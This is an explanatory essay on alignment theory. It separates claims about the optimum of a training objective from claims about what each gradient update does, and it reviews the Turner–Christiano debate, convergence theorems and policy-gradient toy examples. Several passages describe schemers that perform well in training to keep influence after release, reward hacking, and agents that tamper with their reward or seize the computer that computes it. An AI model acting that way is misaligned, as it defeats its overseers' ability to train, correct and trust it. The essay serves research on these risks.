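# What training ends at and what each update does: two kinds of claim about trained AI systems

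## Two kinds of claim about what training produces

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers through training rather than choosing them one by one. They pick a quantity they want to improve, then run an algorithm that repeatedly makes small changes to all the parameters in a direction that improves it. They stop after a great many changes.

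One way to predict what sort of system training will produce is to ask what is common to the parameter settings that score best on the training objective. Another is to ask how the next small update will change the current system. Writers on AI risk use both approaches, sometimes in the same paragraph, but a conclusion from one does not carry over to the other without further premises.

### Objective, update, optimum

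The objective is the quantity that training tries to improve. It assigns a single number, J(θ), to each possible setting of the full list of parameters θ. Machine learning texts more often use a loss, which training lowers, but *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that flipping the sign turns one problem into the other. With the sign flipped where necessary, training always tries to raise J.

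One change to the parameters is an update. Its basic form is:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × gradient of J

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which J would rise if that parameter increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. Together, the slopes give the direction in which J increases fastest. Developers choose the step size, a small positive number. They usually estimate the gradient from a batch of training data, because computing it exactly would require all the data, so each update is a noisy version of the formula.

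A global optimum, or simply an optimum, is a setting of the parameters that no other setting beats on J. A setting that beats its near neighbours but is worse than some distant setting is only a local optimum. *Dive into Deep Learning* plots the loss x·cos(πx) for x between −1 and 2. The curve has a shallow dip near x = −0.3, which is a local optimum, and a much deeper one near x = 1.1, which is the global optimum. According to the University of Toronto course notes *Gradient Descent*, the method is guaranteed to find only a local optimum, and only in the limit of infinite computation. Training can also stall wherever the slopes are nearly zero. For the loss tanh(x), the slope at x = 4 is 0.0013, so updates barely move x even though nearby values of x have a lower loss.

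A large network has many optima. Dive into Deep Learning includes an exercise to prove that, in a network with a single hidden layer of d units, every local optimum has at least d! equivalents. For ten units, that is more than 3.6 million. These equivalents differ only in the order of the units and behave identically, so it doesn't matter which one a run finds. It matters more when two settings have the same J but respond differently to inputs that were not in training, which can also happen.

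*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper on rewards that stand in for what developers want, uses "optimise" to mean running a search process such as gradient descent, whether or not the search reaches an optimum. Readers can easily misread "optimised for reward" as meaning that the system gets as much reward as any system could.

### How language models get their parameters

Developers train a large language model in stages with different objectives. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, writes that the result may look like "glorified auto-complete" yet can do remarkable things. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models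 continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, Meta's pretrained model, gives the name George W. Bush and then continues with senators, executive orders and calendar trivia, as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which is the same model after further training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

Some of that further training is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model example answers and the updates make those answers more probable. The rest is mostly reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. In this setting the model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) spells out the correspondence: the situation is the question plus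 the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The objective, in the notation of *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), is

J(θ) = average of r(o), with questions q drawn from a training set D and outputs o drawn from the policy π(· | q)

The reward r(o) may come from a second network trained on human comparisons of answers, or from a rule that checks the output against a known solution. Either way, it is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the developers want. To raise J, most laboratories use some form of policy gradient, a method that makes a sampled answer more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the average.

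Unlike in a textbook control problem, reinforcement learning on a language model never starts from nothing. How much it changes the model depends partly on the amount of training, and less training presumably leaves more of the pretrained model's habits in place. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at 147,000 GPU-hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that the scale of post-training, the stages after pretraining, increased substantially during 2025, and Anthropic expects the trend to continue.

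### What each claim asserts

An endpoint claim is a claim that the optimum of an objective has some property X. For example, X could be the habit of flattering the user, in a chatbot whose reward comes from human ratings. The claim that the optimum flatters the user has three possible meanings, which need very different support.

It may mean that every optimum flatters. This requires showing that flattery earns reward somewhere in training and that no policy without it does as well, so one honest policy with an equal score refutes the claim. It may mean only that some optimum flatters, which is true whenever flattery does not reduce reward. Or it may mean that the optimum training would actually reach flatters. Unless all the optima are alike with respect to X, settling this version requires facts about the starting point and the order of the updates as well as J. This version also assumes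 that the run reaches an optimum.

A marginal claim is about an update from the parameters as they now are. Let x(θ) measure the property, say the fraction of the chatbot's replies that flatter. A small step along the gradient of J changes x by approximately

step size × (gradient of x · gradient of J)

where the dot is an instruction to multiply the two slopes for each parameter and add up the products. The marginal claim is that this sum is positive. J itself goes up under any small enough step of this kind, unless its gradient is zero. The measure x goes up only if the two gradients agree on balance, and nothing guarantees that they keep agreeing as θ moves.

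Marginal claims also vary in strength. Some are about the next update, on whichever batch comes up. Others are about the average update, which allows single batches to push the wrong way. The strongest cover every update on the path, including updates from parameter settings that training has not reached yet. An experimenter who tests a model today can check only the first two kinds.

### One parameter, two directions

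A simple example has one parameter, θ, and the objective J = −(θ − 3)². J is zero at its optimum, θ = 3, and negative everywhere else. The gradient is 6 − 2θ, so with a step size of 0.1 each update adds 0.1 × (6 − 2θ) to θ.

| Updates so far | Start at θ = 0 | Start at θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 4.60 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 4.28 |
| 5 | 2.02 | 3.66 |
| 10 | 2.68 | 3.21 |
| 20 | 2.97 | 3.02 |

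Let the property be "θ is large", measured by θ itself. Every update raises θ in the left-hand run and lowers it in the right-hand run. The strongest marginal claim is therefore true of one run and its exact opposite is true of the other, even though both approach the same endpoint. Predicting the direction of the next update requires knowing the current value of θ as well as the optimum, which is 3.

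The inference fails in the other direction too, because a quantity can grow with every update and never get very large. In the left-hand run, every update raises θ, however long training continues, but θ never passes 3 because the increments shrink (0.6, then 0.48, then 0.384) and their infinite sum is exactly 3.

Textbooks teach both ways of finding the answer without remarking on the difference. Kneusel (2022), in *Math for Deep Learning*, finds the minimum of the parabola 6x² − 12x + 3 at x = 1 by setting its slope to zero, then finds it again by gradient descent. On a parabola the two methods agree, given a sensible step size. In the table's example, a step size of 0.9 takes the run from 0 to 5.4, then back to 1.08, and it keeps alternating sides of the optimum as it converges. With a step size above 1, each update moves it further from the optimum, though the endpoint claim "the optimum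 is 3" remains true.

*Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL*, a tutorial, trains a policy to guess a number, with a target of 5 and a first guess centred on 0. When the reward is noisy, the largest of three step sizes gets the average guess to 5 soonest, but the average then keeps swinging around 5. Near the target, a single update is about as likely to push the average one way as the other, so a claim about the next update means little.

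In the tutorial's second run, the reward is 1 for a guess within 0.5 of the target and 0 otherwise, and at the start fewer than one guess in a hundred gets a reward. For a long time the updates mostly widen the spread of guesses, because a wider spread lands within that range more often. Once the policy has found the rewarded region, the updates narrow the spread again, and the best policies for this reward have almost no spread. Someone extrapolating from the early updates would have predicted a policy that scatters its guesses ever more widely.

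The objective can include more than the reward. Lambert describes a common addition to J in language-model training, a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model. If we add a similar penalty to the one-parameter case by subtracting (θ − start)², the optimum becomes 1.5 for the run from 0 and 4 for the run from 5. Because the objective now depends on the starting point, an endpoint claim based on the reward alone would be wrong about both runs. Lambert adds that many developers of reasoning models have turned the KL penalty off.

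### Behaviour and motive

So far X has been something an observer could see directly in the system, like a number or a rate of flattering replies. Arguments about advanced AI usually concern a different sort of property, such as whether a model wants to get reward, gain power or be useful to its users.

The formula for J shows why this is harder. J depends on the parameters only through the probabilities of answers to the training questions. Two networks that give the same probabilities therefore have the same J, even if they work differently inside or would behave differently elsewhere. A motive affects J only where it changes behaviour on the training distribution, the range of situations the model encounters in training.

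*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives a simple case. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the environment. Then training that favours agents with high reward equally favours agents that reach the goal and agents that reach red things, and no score from that environment can distinguish these three kinds of agent.

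In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) consider a more realistic example, a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. A reward-seeker, which picks actions because it expects them to be rewarded, would get the highest possible reward. So would what they call a schemer, an agent with a long-term goal that performs well in training in order to keep its influence after release. An agent with a patchwork of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, could also match them. In an idealised version of the example, all three are optima. The claims "some optimum is a schemer" and "some optimum is not a schemer" are then both true, and any claim that all optima share one of these motives is false.

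Mallen and Shlegeris use "motive" for a pattern that favours whatever actions the system believes will lead to a given outcome. They present it as a model of inputs and outputs, with no commitment about internal mechanisms. Turner likewise defines a reward optimizer by its choices, as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. On these definitions, a motive summarises what a system would do, whether or not it has anything like feelings, across many more situations than training contains, especially those where two things that always occurred together in training no longer do. Developers can sometimes create such a situation, as in the tests Mallen and Shlegeris describe, where developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts even if it knows that the developers will then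 try to train the tendency out, whereas a model that cares about its influence after release has a reason to decline.

If two networks have the same J, the same reward for the same answer can still change them differently, because the gradient depends on how a network produces its answers as well as on the answers. A marginal claim about motive can therefore be true even when the optimum doesn't determine the motive, though testing the claim requires a way to measure motives.

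This matters for predictions about advanced AI because training mostly cannot contain the most important situations, such as a real chance to disable oversight. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the coding-agent paper, uses the example of reward hacking, in which current models often get high reward in ways their developers did not intend. If the cause is a coherent desire for reward, a much more capable model with the same desire would have reason to look for new and more drastic ways of getting it. If the cause is a bundle of habits tuned to the training tasks, the follow-up considers competent pursuit of unprecedented strategies unlikely. Behaviour in training may be the same in both cases, so forecasters need other grounds for their predictions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Turner's essay, argues that a system that understands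 the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing actions for their expected reward than by trying to complete the task, so he expects gradient descent to favour choosing actions this way over time. Turner looks at which of the model's existing ways of making decisions each reward strengthens, and expects a desire for reward to be at most a secondary motivation.

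## The case for reasoning from the optimum

In a 2022 reply to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Christiano agreed that gradient descent won't find the optimal policy and that what it finds is probably not purely an optimiser of anything. His argument depends only on comparing a model that chooses actions for their expected reward with one that tries to complete the task. He expected the first to do better once models understand the world well. If one model has a lower loss than another, he argued, that is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to learn the one with the lower loss. He thought possible irregularities in the shape of the loss don't cancel this reason, though he added that his argument isn't a theorem.

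He also answered the worry that small, local updates can never introduce a new way of thinking. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, presumably handled statistical associations between words before it handled their meanings, and gradient descent got it from one to the other. Turner thought reinforcement learning was different because it only scores the answers the model produces, whereas in pretraining the gradient points directly toward the desired output.

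Turner objected more broadly that arguments from selection prove too much, since evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue it. Christiano, who saw evolution's selection as unfinished, replied that people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren and that he would expect more selection to strengthen it.

### A small advantage on every answer

The comparison matters only where the two policies earn different rewards. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, considered training in which reward and task completion agree almost perfectly, except where the model seizes control of its own reward. He found it plausible that a model trained this way could go on caring about the task, because it might never meet the exception. He found this less plausible if there are always small gaps between reward and every other reasonable goal. His example is a model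 trained on human feedback that can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating.

A toy calculation gives a sense of what a small, constant advantage does. Let p be the probability that the model chooses its answer by predicting reward rather than by trying to do the task, and let a single parameter θ control it:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ)

If predicting reward earns g more on average, the gradient is g × p × (1 − p). With a step size of 0.1, these are the approximate numbers of updates that it takes to bring p up to one half:

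| Starting value of p | g = 0.1 | g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| 0.01 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Reward prediction wins from every starting point in the table, as Christiano and Finnveden argue. But it takes ten times as long if the gap is ten times smaller, and roughly ten times as long if the starting probability is ten times smaller. If that probability were exactly zero, the gradient would also be zero and nothing would change.

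Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher in the same discussion, objected that the advantage determines the outcome only if other things are equal. Regularisation, a term that penalises some parameter settings regardless of the reward they earn, could favour one policy even if another consistently earned slightly more reward. In the toy case with g = 0.01, the gradient from reward is never larger than 0.0025, so a constant downward pull of 0.003 on θ would reverse every update.

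### Agents that draw conclusions from their rewards

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a more alarming conclusion without relying on gradient descent. They analyse a formal, idealised agent that learns its goal from observations and plans in an environment it does not fully know. Suppose people send the agent a large reward when something about the world satisfies them, and leave it to work out what that something is. It may conclude that the sending of the reward was what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". Even if the agent arranges for the reward to arrive while the world is in a bad state, it still records a reward. An agent that has drawn this conclusion has an incentive to interfere with how its reward reaches it, which researchers call wireheading.

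Cohen and colleagues derive this from a few assumptions. According to Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, one is that a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a suboptimal one in a game if winning is possible. Another does not hold for an AI with a restricted set of actions, but internet access could make many complex actions available. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

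Their agent already pursues whatever its reward history points to, so we still need a reason to think that training produces one. Turner had this doubt about AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent. He accepts that AIXI would wirehead, but as far as he knows, it is not the limit of any real system trained by reinforcement learning.

The conclusion also depends on how people design the agent. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) studied when an agent has an instrumental goal of tampering with its reward, meaning that tampering is a useful step toward its other goals. They separated changing the reward function from changing its inputs, and described design principles that remove the incentive for each and can be combined to remove both. An endpoint claim that advanced agents tamper therefore applies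 only to particular designs, however capable the agents are.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and his co-authors bring the argument closer to present-day training. An AI good enough at hacking to take over the computer it runs on could tamper with its reward there. In their scenario, the AI has no chance to do this during training and only later reinterprets its past rewards. No update reinforced tampering, so the argument depends entirely on how the AI generalises from the rewards it did get.

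### What the inference needs

An argument from an objective to a property X of the trained model needs six premises. These authors state some and assume the rest.

The network must be able to represent an optimum, or something that scores nearly as well. A real network has a fixed size and limited time to compute each answer, so the best conceivable policy may not fit. Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by idealising their agent. Christiano's argument requires only that the reward-predicting policy fit, though he says a mix of heuristics might be faster or simpler than explicit reasoning about reward.

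The argument also requires the model to try the behaviour that earns the extra reward during training, because a policy gradient learns from the actions the model samples. Under a condition that Finnveden states, the model meets small gaps on ordinary answers, so it doesn't have to find rare behaviour by chance. Christiano also writes that no exploration seems necessary. The agent that Cohen and colleagues describe can reason its way to an action it has never taken.

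Training must also run long enough. Christiano says only "over time", and in the toy calculation the required time varies by a factor of almost a thousand. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* gives a reason to expect optimization for reward to persist. Researchers compete to build methods that get high reward efficiently across many domains, so they discard those that stall, and this selection continues after any single run ends. Turner replied that the added pressure was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward.

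The premise is that all optima share X, or that something picks out one that has it. Finnveden's small gaps rule out a model that cares only about the task as an optimum, because it loses a little reward at each gap. They don't rule out a schemer, which would exploit the gaps as readily as a reward-seeker would. The gaps are therefore better evidence that the optimum games its reward than of why it does. Cohen and colleagues are careful about this premise. In their abstract, they claim only that the agent may settle on the reward-sending hypothesis, and they discuss approaches that might prevent the problem, such as risk aversion and imitation learning.

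Reasoning from the optimum requires a fixed objective, a condition that neither Christiano nor Finnveden states. Developers can change the objective mid-run, for instance by rewriting a reward rule after they spot a loophole. Turner adds that some algorithms learn from a store of past experience that the policy keeps adding to, so the quantity they improve shifts as the policy changes. A model that takes over the computer calculating its reward could change the objective directly.

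Finally, X must carry over to situations outside the training distribution. The scenario in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* depends on this premise more than any other, because it assumes that tampering happens outside training. Christiano's comparison covers only what scores well in training, so predicting what a model will do when it first has a real chance to seize its reward requires the further assumption that it will still choose by expected reward.

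### What the convergence theorems prove

Researchers have proved that training reaches the optimum in one mathematical setting, and the conditions of the proof show how much the result depends on its assumptions. The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice, with finitely many states and actions. Each action brings a reward and moves the agent to a next state with fixed probabilities. The value of a policy from a given state is its average total reward from there on, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t for a discount factor γ below 1.

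Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, analysed a policy with one parameter θ(s,a) for every pair of state and action. Softmax, the rule by which language models also turn scores into token probabilities, converts the parameters into a policy:

π(a | s) = exp θ(s,a) / (sum of exp θ(s,b) over all actions b)

"On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods" proves that under policy gradient, the value of every state converges to the best possible value as the number of updates goes to infinity. The proof assumes that the gradients are exact, that every state has some probability of being the starting state, and that the step size is at most (1 − γ)³/8, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this limit is one eight-millionth.

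The difficulty of the proof is visible in the gradient, whose slope for θ(s,a) is

[1 / (1 − γ)] × d(s) × π(a | s) × A(s,a)

Here d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, with later visits discounted. The advantage, A(s,a), is how much better action a is than the policy's average choice in that state. A slope can be near zero because the action has no advantage, or because the agent rarely reaches the state or rarely picks the action. Agarwal and colleagues first show that no update lowers the value of any state, so the values settle at a limit. They then prove by contradiction that no action does better than the policy at that limit. The optimal policy is deterministic, and softmax gives an action a probability of exactly 1 only if the parameters go to infinity, so training keeps getting closer to the optimum but never reaches it.

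These conditions satisfy most of the six premises. The table can represent every policy, the start distribution covers every state, the reward never changes, and training never ends. No state lies outside the training distribution, so the policy doesn't have to generalize. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether convergence still holds if the start distribution misses some states. Their theorem also covers only value, so when two actions are equally good, it doesn't determine which one the policy ends up taking. That choice might be the X that someone wants to predict.

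Agarwal and colleagues gave no speed for plain softmax policy gradient, and conjectured that it was exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem on which it is at least that bad. With |S| states and step size η, the method needs at least

(c₁ / η) × |S|^(2^(c₂ / (1 − γ)))

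updates to bring the average shortfall in value down to 0.07, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The result holds for γ above 0.96 and a large enough number of states. Li and colleagues allowed the method exact gradients, a policy that starts out choosing uniformly, and a uniform choice of starting state. No state in their problem has more than three actions.

The slowness builds up along a chain of key states. Up to a constant factor, each state takes at least as long as the time for the state two places earlier raised to the power 1.5. If we ignore the constants and the first state needs a million updates, the third needs a billion, the fifth more than 10^13 and the seventh more than 10^20. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, attributes the slowness to the best action having a probability close to zero, which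 shrinks the slope in the formula above. Even an action that was common at the start can become that rare. If it leads to high reward only when the agent also behaves well later on, its advantage may be negative until the agent has learned the later behaviour, and every update until then makes it rarer. So a theorem can guarantee where a run ends even when early updates move some probabilities the wrong way.

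Other versions of the method are much faster. With a penalty on very small action probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues got a bound that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though the penalty changes the objective. They also analysed natural policy gradient, which rescales each update to account for how sensitive the action probabilities are to each parameter. It comes within ε of the best value in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, whatever the number of states and actions. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 updates. Li and colleagues think this contrast explains why practitioners do better with algorithms based on natural policy gradient, such as PPO, which is common in language-model training. Whether the exponential result matters in practice therefore depends on the algorithm. All these bounds also assume exact gradients.

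Language models have no table with a separate entry for each question, so changing one parameter can affect the answers to every question at once. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2026) describes extending the tabular guarantees to language models with pass-or-fail rewards as a challenge. Its main theorem concerns a single question that the model answers correctly with probability J. The gradient of J is J(1 − J) times the "gradient gap", the difference between the average direction that makes correct answers more likely and the average direction that makes wrong ones more likely. J rises toward 1 if it starts above zero, if each step is small enough relative to how well the update aligns with the gap, and if the sum of that alignment, weighted by step size, grows without limit over the run. If the sum stays bounded and the steps shrink fast enough, J stalls below 1.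 Suk and Duan note that the gap may vanish in real language models, in which case their theory predicts stagnation like that observed by other researchers.

### A real agent never tries everything

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner objects to the idea that training covers every possibility. His example is value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly passes each state's estimated value back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world carried an enormous reward, its value would eventually be passed back to the agent's current state, and the agent would go and get it. Real agents don't learn this way. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so nobody would want an agent that explores like that. Turner concludes that the convergence theorems don't apply "even in spirit". In later discussion he extended the point to fine-tuning,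 since a language model won't try every possible string of tokens even once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible strings of just ten.

Agarwal and colleagues give an example that supports him, a chain of states with four actions in each state and a reward only at the far end. If a policy gives the action leading to the reward some probability below one quarter everywhere along a chain of 1,002 states, their bound puts its gradient below 10^−119. Yet the policy's value is at least 125 below the best possible, in a problem where no single reward exceeds 1. Because the gradient is so small, training would look finished when it had hardly begun. The example counts against policy gradient in particular, since algorithms that explore deliberately can solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length.

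A sufficiently capable agent might also avoid some experiences on purpose. Turner imagines an agent whose past rewards came from raspberries, facing a maze with a blueberry that gives a hundred times the reward. If it foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, it may stay out of the maze, and then no update ever pushes it toward them. Jacob Cannell, a commenter, found this combination of abilities bizarre, arguing that an agent that can predict the update can also predict the reward, and would go for the blueberry unless something else held it back. Turner answered that he was only describing one way the picture of a global maximum could fail. Byrnes compared the agent to people who avoid addictive drugs because they foresee what the drugs would do to them.

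Christiano grants that exploration is incomplete but denies that this supports Turner's conclusion. Missing experience explains why a model might fail to learn a particular trick, but not why it would learn "do the task" rather than "get reward", unless the two goals agree in everything the model experiences. He calls that an extremely strong condition. If human raters occasionally prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a model that tries both kinds of answer has experienced a case where the two goals conflict, without any unusual exploration.

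Byrnes responds that reward and task completion may agree closely early in training, and that a model could come out of that period with task completion, reward or both as its goal. He thinks it is hard to predict which. If the goal is mostly task completion, and the model becomes aware enough of its situation to avoid cases where the two diverge, it could keep that goal indefinitely. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher in the thread, added that even without such avoidance, incomplete exploration may leave agents with goals other than reward before training converges. So the two sides would need to know how often reward and task completion diverge on the answers a model produces, and whether that starts before or after the model can influence what it gets trained on. In Finnveden's example, they diverge from the first rated answer, and a model would have to avoid nearly all of its training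 to escape the divergence.

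## The case for reasoning from each update

Turner reasons from how a reward changes the model when it arrives. His essay covers policy gradient methods, for which a formula describes this change exactly.

### What one update does

Suppose a model has answered a question with a string of tokens, o, and received a reward, r(o). In the form that Bereket and Leskovec (2025) give in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, the policy gradient is

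gradient of J = average of [ sum over tokens t of (r(o) − b(s_t)) × gradient of log π(o_t | s_t) ]

Here o_t is one token of the answer and s_t is everything before it, including the question. The gradient of log π(o_t | s_t) is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely after that text. The baseline, b(s_t), estimates the average reward the model gets from that point, so r(o) − b(s_t) is how much better than usual the answer did. The update makes the answer's tokens more likely if it did better than usual and less likely if it did worse. The average is over the current model's answers.

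The formula follows from the definition of J, which is the sum over all possible answers of each answer's probability times its reward. Nobody can list all the answers, so developers need a version they can estimate from samples. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so the gradient of π(o) is π(o) times the gradient of log π(o). The factor of π(o) turns the sum over all answers into an average over the answers the model gives. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) deals with the general case of an agent in an environment. There, J also depends on the probabilities of the environment's responses, but these don't depend on θ, so their gradient is zero and they drop out.

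Developers subtract a baseline to make the updates less noisy. According to OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization*, this leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline depends only on the text so far. This is because the probabilities of the possible next tokens always sum to 1, so the gradient of log π averages to zero over the model's own choices.

As an example, suppose a model can give three replies to a question, and softmax turns one adjustable score per reply into probabilities. Both correct replies earn 1 and the wrong reply earns 0, so the average reward is 0.4, which we use as the baseline. With a step size of 1, a single update has these effects:

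| | Wrong reply | Short correct reply | Long correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| After sampling the wrong reply | 53.6% | 35.5% | 10.9% |
| After sampling the short correct reply | 43.2% | 47.1% | 9.7% |
| After sampling the long correct reply | 49.8% | 29.8% | 20.4% |

If the model gives the short correct reply, the update makes the long one slightly rarer, although the long one would have earned the same reward. Averaged over the replies the model might sample, the update raises the short reply's score by 0.18 and the long reply's by 0.06, only because the model already gives the short reply three times as often.

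A neural network produces all its replies from shared parameters rather than storing a separate score for each, so an update on one question also changes its answers to others, mostly those it handles in a similar way. In Turner's example, an animal that already runs away from wolves gets a fright from a bear. It may learn to run away from large furry animals in general, because that uses a concept it already has.

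The formula also assigns credit crudely. *Policy Gradients*, a set of Stanford course notes, points out that the same reward may go to many unrelated earlier actions. In GRPO, a common method that scores several answers to the same question against one another, every token in an answer gets the same credit. If a correct answer contains an irrelevant remark, the update makes the remark more likely too. These accidental effects cancel out over many answers, unless the remark tends to occur in correct ones. When all the sampled answers earn the same reward, GRPO reinforces none of them, as *ExTra* (2026) explains.

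### Reward as a cause of habits

In the formula, the reward is only a number that multiplies a direction, and in the standard setup the network never receives it as input. Turner starts from these facts in *Reward is not the optimization target* and suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds like something pleasant, with "cognition-updater".

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. When the button is pressed, the robot's network has presumably been processing facts about the trash and the can, so the updates strengthen rules such as "if there is trash in the middle of the visual field, grab it". Later the robot becomes capable enough to understand that the button causes the updates. Turner asks why it would seize the button, since its training has strengthened decisions about trash and none about the button. In his view,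 an agent would become a reward optimizer most directly if it already made some decisions for the sake of reward, which later updates could strengthen.

Turner predicts that a desire for reward will be at most a secondary motivation. He also thinks a reward function is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement than as a statement of how good each outcome is, which is how many people treat it. In his view, developers should ask what kinds of thinking a given schedule builds.

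Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about trained systems that themselves carry out optimization, replied that this conclusion was not new. Van Merwijk wrote that the paper's account of deception makes no sense unless training works by reinforcing computations the model already has. Hubinger pointed out that the paper explicitly says nobody knows how to get an agent to optimize a specified reward function. Turner answered that the paper nonetheless calls reward the "base objective", which in his view encourages the mistake. Van Merwijk saw this as a dispute about terminology, and he and Turner did not disagree about the mathematics. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wrote that he often finds himself explaining the point, which is some evidence that it needed repeating.

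### The blue wall

An obvious objection is that an agent early in training might think "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then do it", and that the updates would strengthen this thought. Turner responds by asking why the robot, if it worked in a room with a blue wall, wouldn't instead think "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, then do it", and have that thought strengthened. His point is that we single out reward because we already have it in mind.

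His example of the only red object makes a similar point, that selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it. This is a claim about scores, so it applies to endpoints as well as updates. It also counts against predicting any particular trait that accompanies reward, including a love of putting trash away.

We can check the blue wall case with the formula. Suppose the robot's probability of grabbing depends on a weighted sum of three features, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent: "there is trash ahead", "grabbing will be rewarded" and "the wall is blue". The first has a weight of 2 and the others 0. All three are present, and the robot grabs with a probability of 0.88, which only the trash feature affects. If the reward is 0.5 above the baseline, the slope for each weight is 0.5 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.06. With a step size of 1, all three weights rise by 0.06, including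 the two that had no effect on the decision.

Now suppose the robot faces the same blue wall with no trash in front of it, grabs anyway and gets 0.5 less than the baseline. Only the blue-wall feature is present, so only its weight changes, falling by 0.24 to about −0.18. The reward feature predicts reward accurately, so it is absent when grabbing fails and keeps its weight. The blue wall is a poor stand-in for reward because it is there whether or not the robot succeeds, so later updates can change its weight without changing the reward feature's. The red object is a better stand-in because it is present only where the reward is.

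Turner's question still matters because the update can strengthen the reward feature only if the network computes it. There is no obvious reason for a robot's network to compute it early on when training starts from random parameters, but pretraining exposes a language model to a great deal of text about how developers train language models. Turner wrote in 2025 that he had not understood in 2022 that pretraining would allow thoughts about reward early in reinforcement learning. He added that training on human ratings may well strengthen those thoughts. He considers the question empirical.

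The calculation also shows why he had to correct the essay. It originally said that, in policy gradient methods, reward reinforces the computations that led to it. But in the robot's first update, the reward feature gained weight although it had not helped earn the reward. In November 2022 he withdrew the claim as untrue in general, and the essay now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. He also replaced a claim that agents that don't think about reward before getting it will not become reward optimizers. He now accepts that an update could connect a prediction of reward to an action, but he describes this as only one of several directions in which an agent's values might develop, so he treats the outcome as a matter of likelihood instead of ruling it out.

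### What a marginal claim needs

Like endpoint claims, marginal claims depend on premises that people often leave out. A marginal claim needs to describe the current policy, since the same reward can change two models differently.

Wei Dai, another commenter, gave a case where this matters: an agent receives its reward as an input, notices that this number depends on its behaviour, and wonders whether to try to increase it. Even if the agent decides against it, Dai argued, a slight change in the parameters toward deciding in favour would raise the expected reward, so there is a gradient toward reward-seeking. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the essay, replied that there is no gradient in that direction if the agent never tries it. Matthew Gray thought there would be one if some parameter already controls how hard the agent tries for reward and trying harder makes rewarded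 actions more likely, because the gradient would then increase that parameter. Turner objected that this assumes a network already organised in a particular way. Where a simpler habit already produces the rewarded action, little gradient remains to build anything else. In the robot example, a weight of 6 on the trash feature would make it grab with a probability of 0.998, and the other two weights would rise by about 0.001 instead of 0.06. The four disagreed about what an unspecified agent contains, which the formula can't settle.

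To make a marginal claim, we also need to know which data the model actually samples. In the table of three replies, the probability of the long correct reply goes up or down depending on which reply the model gives. The average update favours long replies, but there is a 30% chance that the next one does not.

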